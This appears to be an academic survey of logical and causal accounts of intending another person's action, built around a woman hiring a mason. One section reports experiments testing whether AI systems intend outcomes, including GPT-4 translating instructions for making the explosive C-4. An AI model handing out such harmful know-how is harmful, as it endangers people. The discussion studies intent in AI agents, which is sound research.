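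Whether Ana can meet the control condition depends on what control means. If it means a guarantee, she never controls whether Ben comes, just as no employer controls whether her staff turn up. If it means the ability to influence, she can control what Ben does while he remains free to refuse. The version of the condition discussed earlier requires her to believe that he would come if she intended it, given what else she expects. She can believe this if she knows his preferences and expects him to act on them, so she can intend that he build the wall even if the control condition is true.

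The wall is therefore a recalcitrant end for her only when she doubts that she can influence him. She may well doubt it, because she probably doesn't know what the other job is worth to Ben. Suppose she thinks £80, £90, £100, £110 and £120 are equally likely. A bonus of £25 makes her wall worth £95 to him, which exceeds only the two lowest values, so she gives the bonus a 40% chance of working. A bonus of £55 makes the wall worth £125 to him, which exceeds all five values.

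Suppose a wall by Friday is worth £400 more to her than a later one, and she pays the bonus only if he comes. Offering £25 is then worth £150 to her on average, and offering £55 is worth £345 because he is certain to come. She should offer £55, and the wall is then no longer a recalcitrant outcome. If she could afford only £25, she would have to pursue the wall with a 40% chance that he comes.

The formula can't represent this 40%. Under the formula, an offer of £25 doesn't influence Ben at all if the other job is worth £100 to him, but influences him completely if it is worth £90. That is acceptable as a definition of *successful* influence, but Ana has to decide what to offer before she knows how much the other job is worth to him.

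Ben may also be unpredictable, taking the better offer nine times out of ten. In the model, choosing the other job would be a lapse from rationality, and the model would represent him the same way as a man who never lapses. Bonnet and colleagues hope to add degrees of belief to their framework, which would help with Ana's ignorance more than with Ben's lapses.

### Checking influence by computer

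With two people and three fruits, one can work out by hand whether one agent influences another. For larger cases one would want to use a computer, but STIT trees are typically infinite.

In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that*, Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin replace the tree with a finite list of which facts are true now, which agent controls which fact, and which agent is attempting to change which fact. If an agent controls a fact and attempts to change it, the fact flips at the next step; otherwise it stays the same. The list therefore determines everything that will happen, and the program finds the alternatives by varying what the agents attempt.

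They prove that checking a formula against such a list is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, although the time may grow much faster.

In their example, one person controls the heating and another controls the window. At first the heating is off and the window is open. The second person wants to save energy, so she prefers the window to be closed whenever the heating is on, and otherwise doesn't care. The first person then switches on the heating. The second person can still leave the window open, but every rational choice she has now closes it, so the first person has influenced her to close it. Ana's bonus would work the same way, with Ana controlling whether the bonus is on offer and Ben controlling whether the wall goes up.

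In this model, unlike Lorini and Sartor's, Ben's rational choices follow from the outcomes he prefers. Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that their logic doesn't explain how preferences over outcomes make a choice rational. But in both models the modeller specifies the preferences in advance. The same is true of the model of Bonnet and colleagues, in which no action changes how good a given course of events is for anyone. A bonus fits these models easily because Ben already wanted money. It is harder to use them to describe a case in which Ana shows Ben the old photographs of the garden and he starts to care about the wall himself.

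The framework of Herzig and colleagues allows one agent to control directly what another attempts. Their examples are someone with the authority to give orders and the sirens in the *Odyssey*, who can make Ulysses try to swim to their island. To protect himself, Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast. He still tries to reach the island when the sirens sing, but he has given up control over whether he gets there. The sirens change what he attempts without giving him a reason, whereas Ana has to make the wall the better choice for Ben.

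### From influence to intention

The person who switched on the heating may only have been cold, and may not have thought about the window she influenced somebody to close. Ana could influence Ben in the same way. Suppose that on Tuesday a friend tells Ana she needs a mason, and Ana recommends Carl, not knowing that the friend has already offered the job to Ben. The friend hires Carl, and Ben, who now has nothing to do on Thursday, agrees to build Ana's wall. Ana has influenced him by Lorini and Sartor's definition, but not by Bonnet and colleagues', because she didn't know that she was influencing him. If she had known and not cared, she would have influenced him by both definitions, but she still wouldn't have recommended Carl in order to get her wall.

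To describe a commitment like Ana's, we need to combine influence with what she prefers and believes. Logicians already have the means to do so. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, for example, extend STIT with operators for knowledge, belief, obligation and intention, in order to distinguish several ways of being responsible for something. For Ana on Tuesday at six, a first attempt might be:

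> Pref F DStit(Ben) wall ∧ ¬Bel wall ∧ Bel ◇SInfl(Ana, Ben) wall

Ana prefers that Ben see to the wall, doesn't believe that the wall already stands, and believes that she can strongly influence him to see to it. The last condition replaces the dependence belief, which allowed intentions about the weather. The new condition rules these out, because there is nobody whose rational choices Ana could direct towards sunshine.

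Strong influence also gives the right result for the general who has lost contact with his marching troops but could still blow up a bridge on their route. If we treat the troops as one agent who will rationally obey, then by leaving the bridge alone he sees to it that every rational choice of theirs takes them across. This isn't inevitable, because he could destroy the bridge, so he can still intend the march. The same feature of strong influence gave Ana undeserved credit for a bonus that Ben didn't need, but it is useful here because the general still has a plan to rule out, namely blowing up the bridge.

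For Ana at 40% the last condition is too demanding, since she doesn't believe that she can influence Ben. It would be enough that she doesn't rule it out:

> ¬Bel ¬◇SInfl(Ana, Ben) wall

This is a very weak condition, as weak as requiring that she not believe herself powerless to affect the result. She must also keep the goal, look for means to it and reject plans that conflict with it. Otherwise she would only be hoping that Ben will come and noticing that she might be able to help.

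Even all of this doesn't ensure that Ana has carried out her intention. Suppose she is committed to Ben's building the wall and plans to offer him a bonus at six. At four she has coffee with her friend and recommends Carl, purely as a favour. By six Ben is free, and he phones her before she can make her offer. Ana influenced Ben, but her commitment wasn't why she recommended Carl. She would have carried out her intention if she had recommended Carl *because* she expected this to lead Ben to build her wall. None of these formulas can express that, since they describe what Ana prefers, believes and chooses, but not why she chooses it.

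## Requests, orders, offers and threats

Ana can influence Ben without speaking to him, as she did when she recommended Carl to her friend, but people usually get a mason by asking one. Unlike changing Ben's options without his knowledge, a request works only if he understands what Ana wants him to do.

### From Ana's intention to Ben's

On Tuesday Ana phones Ben and says, "Could you rebuild my garden wall by Friday?" If her request succeeds, five things happen:

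1. Ana intends that Ben rebuild the wall.
2. She says something that expresses this intention.
3. Ben recognises what she intends him to do.
4. He sees a reason to do it.
5. He forms an intention of his own to build the wall.

Paul Grice's account of meaning explains why Ben's recognition matters. Grice held that a speaker who means something intends her hearer to respond in some way, and intends him to do so partly because he recognises this intention. Suppose Ana leaves photographs of the rubble in the café where Ben has lunch, hoping he will offer his services. She may get her wall this way, but she hasn't asked for it, because her plan works just as well if Ben never finds out who left the photographs. When she phones him, she relies on his realising that she wants him to come.

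A request can fail at any of these points. Ana may be phoning only to please her brother and hoping that Ben will refuse, in which case she has no intention for him to recognise. Ben may not hear her because the line is bad. He may take her words only as a question about whether he is able to come, and truthfully answer that he could. He may understand her perfectly and prefer a better-paid job. Or he may agree that he has good reason to come but not yet decide, and say he will see how the week goes.

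What Ana should do next depends on what went wrong. If Ben misunderstood her, she can speak more plainly. If he prefers the other job, she has to give him a better reason to come, and if he is putting off the decision, she can ask for an answer by tonight.

### Requests as parts of a plan

Khan and Lespérance (2005), in *ECASL*, define a request as telling someone what one intends:

> Request(Ana, Ben, φ) = Inform(Ana, Ben, Int(Ana) φ)

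In their model, Ana can inform Ben only of what she knows to be true, and once she has informed him, he knows it too. So every request is sincere and understood. Khan and Lespérance prove that after Ana's request Ben will intend φ, provided that he is willing to serve her in this matter and doesn't already intend that φ be false. If he intends to work elsewhere on Thursday and knows that he can't do both jobs, her request doesn't change his intentions. Khan and Lespérance assume his willingness without explaining it.

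The definition also leaves out part of Grice's account. A chess player who tells his opponent "I intend you to resign by move thirty" informs her of his intention, but he isn't making a request. To request that she resign, he would have to intend her to do so partly because he has told her what he wants.

Khan and Lespérance mainly aim to explain how an agent who intends a result comes to intend particular actions, some of which another agent must perform. In their example, an agent intends that a safe be open. She doesn't know the combination, and dialling a wrong one makes the safe explode. But she knows that another agent has the combination and is willing to help. So her plan is that she asks him for it, he tells her, and she dials it.

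The plan "dial the right combination" would also open the safe, but she can't follow it because she doesn't know the combination. Khan and Lespérance require that at every point in a plan, the planner either knows what to do next or knows that it is another agent's turn and that this agent knows what to do and intends to do it. She is *able* to achieve a goal if she knows of a plan that meets this requirement and knows that carrying it out will achieve the goal. Her plan for the safe meets the requirement because her request makes the other agent intend to tell her the combination.

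The first step of her plan is to request the combination, which requires her to inform the other agent that she intends him to reveal it. She must therefore already intend this, but at the start she intends only that the safe be open, so she cannot yet make the request. Khan and Lespérance solve this by adding an act of *committing* to a plan, after which the agent intends that its steps happen. Once she has committed to the plan, she intends that the other agent tell her the combination, so she can ask for it.

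Ana's case is similar. She first intends that the wall stand again, then commits to a plan in which she phones Ben and he builds it. She now intends both to phone him and that he build the wall. On the piggy-back reading, her intention about Ben is really an intention to do something herself. In Khan and Lespérance's model, the two intentions are separate and come from the same plan.

Khan and Lespérance prove that an agent who acts rationally and is able to achieve everything she intends will eventually achieve it, assuming that nothing happens outside her plan. To be able in their sense, she has to know that the people she asks will do their part. If Ana gives Ben a 40% chance of agreeing, she has no plan that meets this requirement, so she isn't able to get the wall rebuilt.

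The planner must also decide in advance which actions the others will perform, although she can leave out some details, such as the combination itself. This suits asking Ben to come in by the side gate better than asking him to rebuild the wall, since Ana doesn't know how to build a wall and is hiring a mason for that reason. Khan and Lespérance leave for future work the case where helpers choose their own means.

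### Offers, threats and appeals

If Ben refuses, Ana can argue with him. In *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) model negotiation between self-interested agents who may be lying, so a message changes nothing in the hearer's mind until he has evaluated it. They define an argument as a message meant to change the hearer's intentions. Since they require a hearer's intentions to be consistent, Ana may have to get Ben to give up one intention before he can adopt another.

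They formalise six kinds of argument that people use in negotiations. Ana could use any of them.

| Argument | What Ana might tell Ben after he refuses |
|---|---|
| promise of a reward | She will pay him £40 extra if he comes. |
| threat | She will write a bad review if he doesn't come. |
| appeal to a past promise | He promised her a day's work when she lent him her trailer. |
| counterexample | He says that rushed jobs hurt his back, but he did one last week and was fine. |
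| appeal to prevailing practice | Carl does rushed jobs all the time, and his back is fine. |
| appeal to self-interest | The wall faces the main road, so hundreds of people will see his work. |

Ana uses a reward or a threat to change what will happen to Ben if he comes or stays away, and the other arguments to point out something she thinks he has forgotten or overlooked. Kraus and colleagues therefore recommend appeals to self-interest for hearers who lack information or don't draw every conclusion from what they know.

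Their rule for rewards is roughly as follows. Ana offers to do β in return for Ben's doing α if she believes that:

- α would frustrate one of Ben's goals,
- β would achieve another of his goals, which he prefers to the first,
- he will find the offer credible, and β is a suitable reward to choose.

The £40 bonus in the earlier invented example fits this rule, because it outweighs the extra £30 that the other job is worth to Ben. A threat works similarly, except that β would frustrate a goal that Ben prefers to the one he gives up by complying. If a bad review would cost him £50 in lost work, taking the £100 job would leave him with £50, so he would do better to build the wall for £70.

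Ana has to pay the bonus if her offer works, but she has to write the review only if her threat fails. At that point the review can't get her a wall by Friday, and writing it will take her an evening, so Ben has reason to doubt that she would write it. According to Kraus and colleagues, he should consider what she would lose by carrying out the threat and how much she cares about her credibility. If she has already written the review, and it will appear on Friday unless she cancels it, he has much less reason for doubt. They call a threat with such prior arrangements *bounded*. They also point out that threats without such arrangements are useless against a hearer with no memory, because carrying them out wouldn't make him believe the next one.

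Their worked example is a dispute between a labour union and a company's management. On 1 October, the management asks the union not to request a wage increase on 1 December, and threatens to lay off workers if it does. When the union evaluates this message the next day, its position is as follows:

- It has the goals of getting the increase and of preventing unemployment, and it prefers preventing unemployment.
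- It believes that if it asks for the increase it will get it, and the management will fail to save money. If it doesn't ask, there will be no increase and the management will save money.
- It believes that layoffs would cause unemployment.
- It believes that the management has the goal of saving money but not the goal of preventing unemployment.

The layoffs would frustrate the goal the union cares about more, which is preventing unemployment. The threat is credible because the union knows of no management goal that layoffs would frustrate. The union therefore forms the intention not to ask for the increase, to help prevent the layoffs. It drops the goal of higher wages, though it may still desire them. If it had preferred higher wages to preventing unemployment, it would have asked for them even if it was certain that the layoffs would follow.

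This reasoning has a gap. The management has told the union that it will lay people off if the union asks, but not that everyone will keep their jobs if it doesn't. The union's new intention makes sense only if not asking makes layoffs less likely. That doesn't follow from the formula for the threat, although people usually take "if you ask, we'll lay people off" to imply it.

It is also unclear whether the management is making a threat. It claims it would need the layoffs to pay for the higher wages. If this is true, and it would lay people off whether or not it had warned the union, it is only telling the union about a consequence of raising wages. Kraus and colleagues draw this distinction in another example, in which one agent points out to another that insisting on a task will delay the whole project. They class this as an appeal to self-interest.

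### Acting on somebody else's decision

Ben weighs Ana's offer before he accepts it, but if she tells him on Thursday to leave a gap for the gate, he will probably do so without weighing it. In *Social Mental Shaping*, Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001) explain how people's roles can make them ready to do what others want. Someone who becomes a secretary may adopt the goal of fulfilling the boss's goals when required, even while the boss's post is vacant. When a boss arrives and asks for a letter, the secretary doesn't need to be separately persuaded to write it.

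Philosophers disagree about what happens in the secretary's mind at that point. The *reason-giving view* is that every directive works by giving the hearer a further reason, and he then decides for himself what to do. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, describes Joseph Raz's version as the most popular. Raz thinks an order gives the hearer a reason to do as he is told and a reason not to act on certain other reasons, which the person in authority has already considered. If an architect has compared lime mortar with cement and tells Ben to use lime, Ben has a reason to use lime and a reason not to act on his own comparison.

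Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues instead that a person can act *directly* on someone else's intention. He compares this with acting on one's own earlier decisions. When six o'clock came on Tuesday, Ana didn't have to decide again whether to phone Ben, and if she had needed to, her earlier decision would not have settled the matter. Roth thinks communication can carry an intention from one person to another, much as memory carries it from one day to the next. On this *transmission view*, when Ana tells Ben to leave a gap, he comes to intend to leave one, but he is carrying out her decision rather than making his own.

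Roth thinks Ben can overrule Ana's instruction, and a crazy one would make him think again, as a crazy decision of his own would. Ana also needs the authority to settle the matter, and her authority may be narrow. Ben may let her decide where the gate goes but not how to mix mortar, which she knows nothing about. Her authority also commits her to Ben. If she tells him to bring the bricks through the side gate and then locks it, she lets him down.

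Ben may give Ana this authority by taking the job, but Roth doubts that consent explains every case. At an accident, a stranger tells a bystander to call an ambulance, and the bystander does. He had no chance to grant the stranger authority beforehand. If he grants it after hearing the instruction, he seems to be deciding for himself whether to call. Roth suggests that people may have some limited authority over one another just because they are social beings. But the reason-giving view explains this more simply. Somebody is hurt, which is an excellent reason to call an ambulance, and the stranger's instruction makes clear who should do it.

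### Whose purpose an action serves

Story applies Roth's idea to directives in general. In his example, his wife phoned and asked him to find a document. She told him to look in the filing cabinet, then under the bed, and finally in a coffee table, where he found it. He was acting on her intentions and for her reasons, so he thinks his action was partly hers.

Philosophers might call this *vicarious action*, in which one person acts but another's purpose explains the action. In one of Story's examples, a soldier guards a door only for his pay, while his commander needs it guarded for a larger objective. Story thinks the soldier's action also has the commander's purpose, and fails if it does nothing for the objective, even though the soldier doesn't care about it. In another example, a chief executive has a spokesman announce false profits. Both are responsible for the announcement, and Story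 thinks her responsibility would be puzzling if she had merely given him a reason to make it.

However, people can be responsible for what others do even when they influenced them only by giving them reasons. If a landlord pays someone to burn down a building for the insurance money, the landlord is responsible for the fire and it serves his purpose, even though the arsonist may have weighed the payment against the risk and made up his own mind. Similarly, if Ana wants the wall to keep out a neighbour's dog, building it serves that purpose even if Ben accepted the job purely for the bonus. So an action can serve another person's purpose whether or not the person who performs it decided for himself.

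### What would tell the two views apart

The two views differ over whether Ben makes his own decision between understanding Ana's instruction and intending to follow it. Watching how firmly he sticks to the instruction won't settle this, because on both views he ends up with an intention, and intentions are normally stable.

It may help to know what Ben thinks about when he hears Ana's instruction. Story distinguishes deliberating about whether to do something from deliberating about whether to comply. If Ben asks himself whether a gap is a good idea, he is treating the instruction as advice. If he only asks whether the gap is Ana's to decide, he is leaving the decision to her. But this doesn't rule out Raz's version of the reason-giving view, on which Ben also has a reason not to act on his own assessment of the gap.

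Considerations that Ana doesn't know about are a better test. Suppose she tells Ben to make the gap a metre wide, and he notices that a slightly wider gap would save him from cutting a few bricks. On Story's reading of Raz, her instruction gives him no reason to ignore this saving, because she hasn't considered it. He should therefore weigh it, even if her instruction easily outweighs it. On the transmission view, he can treat the width as settled unless he finds a reason serious enough to reopen the question. If he notices the saving but doesn't weigh it, that is evidence for transmission. The difference would be hard to observe, though, because weighing a trivial saving against a clear instruction takes almost no time.

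Insincere orders show that the transmission view can't explain how every directive works. Story mentions a sadistic drill sergeant who orders a recruit to perform an exhausting task, intending him to fail. Story accepts that the sergeant transmits no intention that the recruit succeed, since he has none. But the recruit may obey just as he would obey a sincere order. The reason-giving view can explain his obedience in both cases by the recruit's fear of punishment.

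Young children are a problem for the reason-giving view. A small boy may look both ways before crossing the road because his mother tells him to, without understanding that this is for his safety. Three-year-olds regularly do what they are told, but Story suggests that they may lack the concepts needed to recognise an order as a reason. A defender of the reason-giving view could reply that the boy wants to please his mother and can act for this reason without the concept of a reason. How convincing this is depends on how much thought the defender requires between hearing an order and obeying it.

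Ana may need both kinds of influence. On Tuesday she has no authority over Ben, so she has to give him a reason to take the job. If he takes it and lets her decide where the gate goes, then on Thursday he may act directly on her decision. Velleman allowed that people with authority can settle what others will do, and Ana now has a little authority. As long as Ben is building, she can settle where he leaves the gap, but he can still stop work and go home.

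## Telling from behaviour whether an agent intends another's action

When Ana recommended Carl to her friend as a favour, she unintentionally led Ben to build her wall. She might have used the same words if she had recommended Carl to free Ben for Thursday. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what she would have done if Ben's decision hadn't depended on her.

We can't answer this question in STIT, because its trees represent what could happen but not what *would* have happened. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) therefore defines intention using structural causal models.

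### Holding Ben's decision fixed

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. A model of Ana's £40 bonus needs three variables. The first is whether she offers the bonus. The second is Ben's decision, and its equation specifies that he decides to build if she offers the bonus and to take another job if she doesn't. The third is whether the wall stands by Friday, which it does if he decides to build.

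To work out what would happen if Ben were going to build anyway, we replace the equation for his decision with the fixed value "build". The other equations stay the same, so the wall goes up whether or not Ana offers the bonus.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent assigns probabilities to the possible models and values to the outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose again that a wall by Friday is worth £400 more to Ana than a later one. Offering the bonus is worth £360 to her, and not offering it is worth nothing. But if Ben were going to build anyway, not offering it would be worth £400, so she would not offer it. His decision is therefore part of why she offers the bonus.

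In general, an agent intends to affect certain variables by an action if they belong to a set that meets two conditions:

1. If all the variables in the set were certain to take the values that the action would give them, some alternative would be at least as good for her.
2. No smaller part of the set meets the first condition.

The definition uses sets because people can have several sufficient reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were certain anyway, so he intends both. The second condition excludes any bystander deaths he doesn't care about.

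It also excludes Ben's decision when that is only a side effect. Suppose Ana's wall is already finished, and she recommends Carl because pleasing her friend is worth £20 to her and costs her £1 in effort. She knows that Ben will lose the friend's job and decide to work in the next town, but she doesn't care. If Ben were going to work there anyway, she would still recommend Carl. If her friend were certain to be just as pleased without the recommendation, she wouldn't make it. So she intends to please her friend and doesn't intend to affect Ben's decision.

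Intending to affect something differs from intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to *bring about* a result if she intends to affect the variable in question, thinks the result possible, and thinks no other possible result would be better.

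This definition allows Ana to intend something she doubts will happen. The £25 offer from the earlier example had a 40% chance of working and was worth £150 to her on average. If Ben would act the same way without the offer, she would get £160 on average by not making it. So she intends to affect his decision, and since building is the best result, she intends to get him to build.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that at such odds people would often say "hopes" instead of "intends", as with someone who buys a lottery ticket. By their definition, the buyer intends to win. This is less strange if the definition describes the intention *with which* someone acts, because she does buy the ticket in order to win, even if she isn't committed to winning.

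### Which alternatives and which variables

The verdict depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Suppose Ana also wants Ben to have the work because he has had a bad year, and this is worth £50 to her. Carl could build the wall instead, for £20 more than Ben's usual price.

| Ana's option | Value to her |
|---|---|
| offer Ben the bonus | £400 + £50 − £40 = £410 |
| hire Carl | £400 − £20 = £380 |
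| do nothing | £0 |

If we compare the bonus with doing nothing, Ana intends both that the wall stand and that Ben have work. But if we compare it with hiring Carl, she intends only that Ben have work, since she would get the wall either way. If we include both alternatives, we again find that she intends only that Ben have work, which is odd because she has spent the week trying to get a wall.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a philanthropist who cares about both schools and clinics but seems to intend only the schools. They suggest comparing an action with a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. In Ana's case, comparing the bonus with doing nothing explains why she hires a mason at all, while comparing it with hiring Carl explains why she hires Ben. The second comparison can show that she has a social end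 and doesn't regard Ben merely as a means to a wall.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome also depends on which variables the model uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, she intends his death.

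Similarly, when Ana offers Ben the bonus, he turns down another customer. If the model has separate variables for his building the wall and his turning down the customer, Ana intends only the first. If a single variable records which job he takes, she intends him to take hers instead of the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine one thing without the other. Ana can easily imagine Ben doing both jobs, so separate variables describe her better.

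The definition can also miss a goal when the model has too few variables. Suppose Ana wants the wall but also values Ben's decision to build it for its own sake, and the model has no separate variable for his having work. Fixing his decision removes her reason for offering the bonus, because the wall follows from the decision, but fixing only the wall leaves her with a reason. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend the wall. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who wants good grades and also the job they will get her. Their definition wrongly implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. They solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her.

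### Results that would have come about anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in the definition of intending to bring about a result. Under this definition, an agent can count as intending a result it can't influence, or as not intending the result it acted to bring about.

Suppose Ana doesn't know whether her brother has secretly paid Ben to build her wall. If he has, Ben will build it at the brother's expense whatever Ana does. If he hasn't, Ben will build it only if Ana offers him a bonus, and then at her expense. So she offers the bonus. She intends to affect what Ben does, and the best possible result is that he builds at her brother's expense. The 2018 definition therefore implies that she intends to bring about this result, which she can't influence, and that she doesn't intend Ben to build at her own expense, even though this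 is why she offered the bonus.

Ward and colleagues solve both problems by fixing results only in some circumstances. Roughly, an agent *intentionally causes* a result in the actual circumstances if:

- guaranteeing it there, perhaps together with other results and in other circumstances, would make some alternative at least as good for the agent, and
- guaranteeing fewer results, or guaranteeing them in fewer circumstances, would not.

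If Ana's brother has paid, guaranteeing that Ben builds changes nothing, so the second condition excludes those circumstances and removes the first fault. The definition also doesn't require the result to be the best one possible, which removes the second fault. If Ana's brother hasn't paid, she intentionally causes Ben to build at her expense.

Ward and colleagues prove that when an agent intentionally causes a result, the agent's decision is an actual cause of that result in its own model of the world. Ana therefore can't intentionally cause sunshine if she believes nothing she does affects the weather, though the logical definition of "intention to be" sometimes allowed her to intend it.

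### Guaranteeing the result and watching

These definitions require us to know what an agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a *behavioural* definition, which replaces the comparison of values with an observation of whether the agent changes what it does when we guarantee the result. Suppose somebody tells Ana before she phones that Ben has already decided to come. If she then drops the bonus, this is evidence that she was going to offer it to get him to come.

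The two definitions agree if the agent always does what is best for it under any such change, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. People often don't meet this condition. Ana may stick with the bonus without reconsidering it when she hears the news, as the planning theory recommends when the stakes are small. The behavioural test would then find no intention to affect Ben's decision, although she settled on the bonus in order to affect it.

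Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with the coin in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. The definition requires checking every combination of results, which they didn't do. For the first agent, the experiment therefore shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

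They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding the guarantee to the user's message.

| Situation | GPT-4's reply without the guarantee | What the added words guaranteed | GPT-4's reply with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. | call for emergency help and don't self-treat | An ambulance is on its way. | chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
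| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". | hints at a long yellow fruit | The user says "banana". | agrees and stops hinting |
| GPT-4 has the same instructions. | the same hint | The user says "apple". | keeps hinting at a banana |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4. | translates them | The user already knows how to make C-4. | refuses |

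The banana test is closest to Ana's case, because the result is something another person does. It is also the best designed. The "apple" version shows that GPT-4 doesn't stop hinting just because the user names a fruit. In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", as one would expect if it intended the means as well as the end.

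Taken literally, the test also implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it didn't intend the user to learn it. Or it may have known what they were for all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case the original translation may have been intentional.

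Naming C-4 without claiming to know how to make it would be a useful control. If GPT-4 still refused, it would be responding to the word and not to the guaranteed result. The same difficulty can arise with people. If Ana hears that Ben has decided to come, she also learns that he is keen on the job, and she may drop the bonus because she now expects she can bargain.

Ward and colleagues present these as demonstrations. They show one exchange for each version and don't report how often GPT-4 gives the same response, though they note that small differences in wording can change its replies. The results are therefore more useful as examples of how to apply the test than as evidence of what GPT-4 intends.

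### Measuring the evidence

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it intends a result. He represents the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. He compares three probabilities of reaching the result: the highest and lowest that any allowed way of acting would give (P_max and P_min), and the one the agent's way of acting gives (P_agent).

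> agency = P_max − P_min
>
> intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose Ana could make the chance that Ben builds as high as 90% or as low as 10%, and her action makes it 70%. Her agency is then 0.8 and her intention quotient is 0.75. If her agency were close to zero, even a quotient of 1 would be poor evidence that she intends Ben to build, because she could hardly have affected the result.

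Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocked the view and the road was slippery. He had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the opportunity. Along the recorded drive, its average quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, far below the 0.5 he required for a verdict. He therefore also examined similar drives, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Across 21 drives, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the agency 0.50, and the method found evidence of intent.

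He then compared this car with two others, using 0.75 and 0.25 as the thresholds for evidence of intentional and non-intentional behaviour.

| Car's programming | Drives examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

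The verdicts match how he programmed the cars, but he built both the cars and the scenario to illustrate the method, and he calls his choice of thresholds arbitrary. He hasn't compared the verdicts with people's judgements. His account partly builds on *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the measure.

The method doesn't model what the agent believes, so a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would seem to be speeding on purpose in slow zones. The quotient also can't separate goals from side effects when the two always go together. If Ana does everything she can to get Ben to build, she also does everything she can to make him turn down the other customer, so she gets a high quotient for both. Examining other situations helps only if Ben could do both jobs in some of them.

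Cano Córdoba treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment, so Ben's decision would be a chance event. He argues that this makes no difference to the agent as long as the probabilities are accurate. This is reasonable for asking what Ana is trying to get Ben to do, but he leaves shared intentions aside.

### Reasons Ana has and reasons she acts on

In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain actions from the top down, by assuming that people maximise utility. He follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that finding out someone's intention means finding out why she is acting as she is, whether or not the action is rational. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule.

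Compagno proposes starting from observed behaviour. He adds labels to a causal model to mark an agent's action and which of its effects she wants. To test whether people light fires for heat, one can observe whether they still light them when the room is already warm. One should also vary the light in the room, in case they want the fires for light. By his criterion, an agent intends an effect if she would not have acted had she not wanted it. The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues is similar and also does not use a utility function, so his objection applies less to their test than to the 2018 definition.

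Ana's coffee with her friend is the easiest case for assessing his objection. In each of the three versions below, she is committed to Ben's building her wall, and recommending Carl frees Ben to do it. The logical definitions describe her commitment, so under them she can count as intending that Ben build it in all three. The causal definitions concern whether she recommends Carl *with the intention* that Ben build it.

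| Version | Verdict of the causal definitions |
|---|---|
| Ana doesn't know that her friend was going to hire Ben. | no |
| She knows, and would have found it too awkward to recommend Carl for any other reason. | yes |
| She knows, but is thinking only of her friend, for whose sake she would have recommended Carl anyway. | yes |

The first two verdicts are right, and they draw a distinction that the logical definitions miss. The third seems wrong. Like Louis with his bomb, Ana values two results, either of which would be reason enough to act. Under the causal definitions, she therefore intends both, although she was thinking of only one. This supports Compagno's complaint, because the definitions identify the reasons Ana *has* and treat her as acting on all of them.

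But Compagno's own criterion fails for Louis. He planted the bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and he would still have planted it if he had wanted only one of them dead. The criterion therefore implies that he intended neither death. It is right about Ana in the third version only because it excludes every reason she didn't need in order to act.

Neither approach can get both cases right, because Ana and Louis would respond the same way if somebody guaranteed either result or both. Their later behaviour may be better evidence. If Ana recommended Carl partly to free Ben, she has reason to check that her friend has hired Carl before she decides how much to offer Ben at six.

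## Intentions that depend on each other

Up to now, Ben has only had to decide whether to do what Ana wants. Now suppose he has a bad wrist and can't move the rubble, so he will come on Thursday only if Ana clears it on Wednesday evening. Ana has no use for cleared ground without a wall, so she will clear it only if Ben is coming. Each person's intention now makes sense only if the other also intends to do their part.

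### Making dinner together

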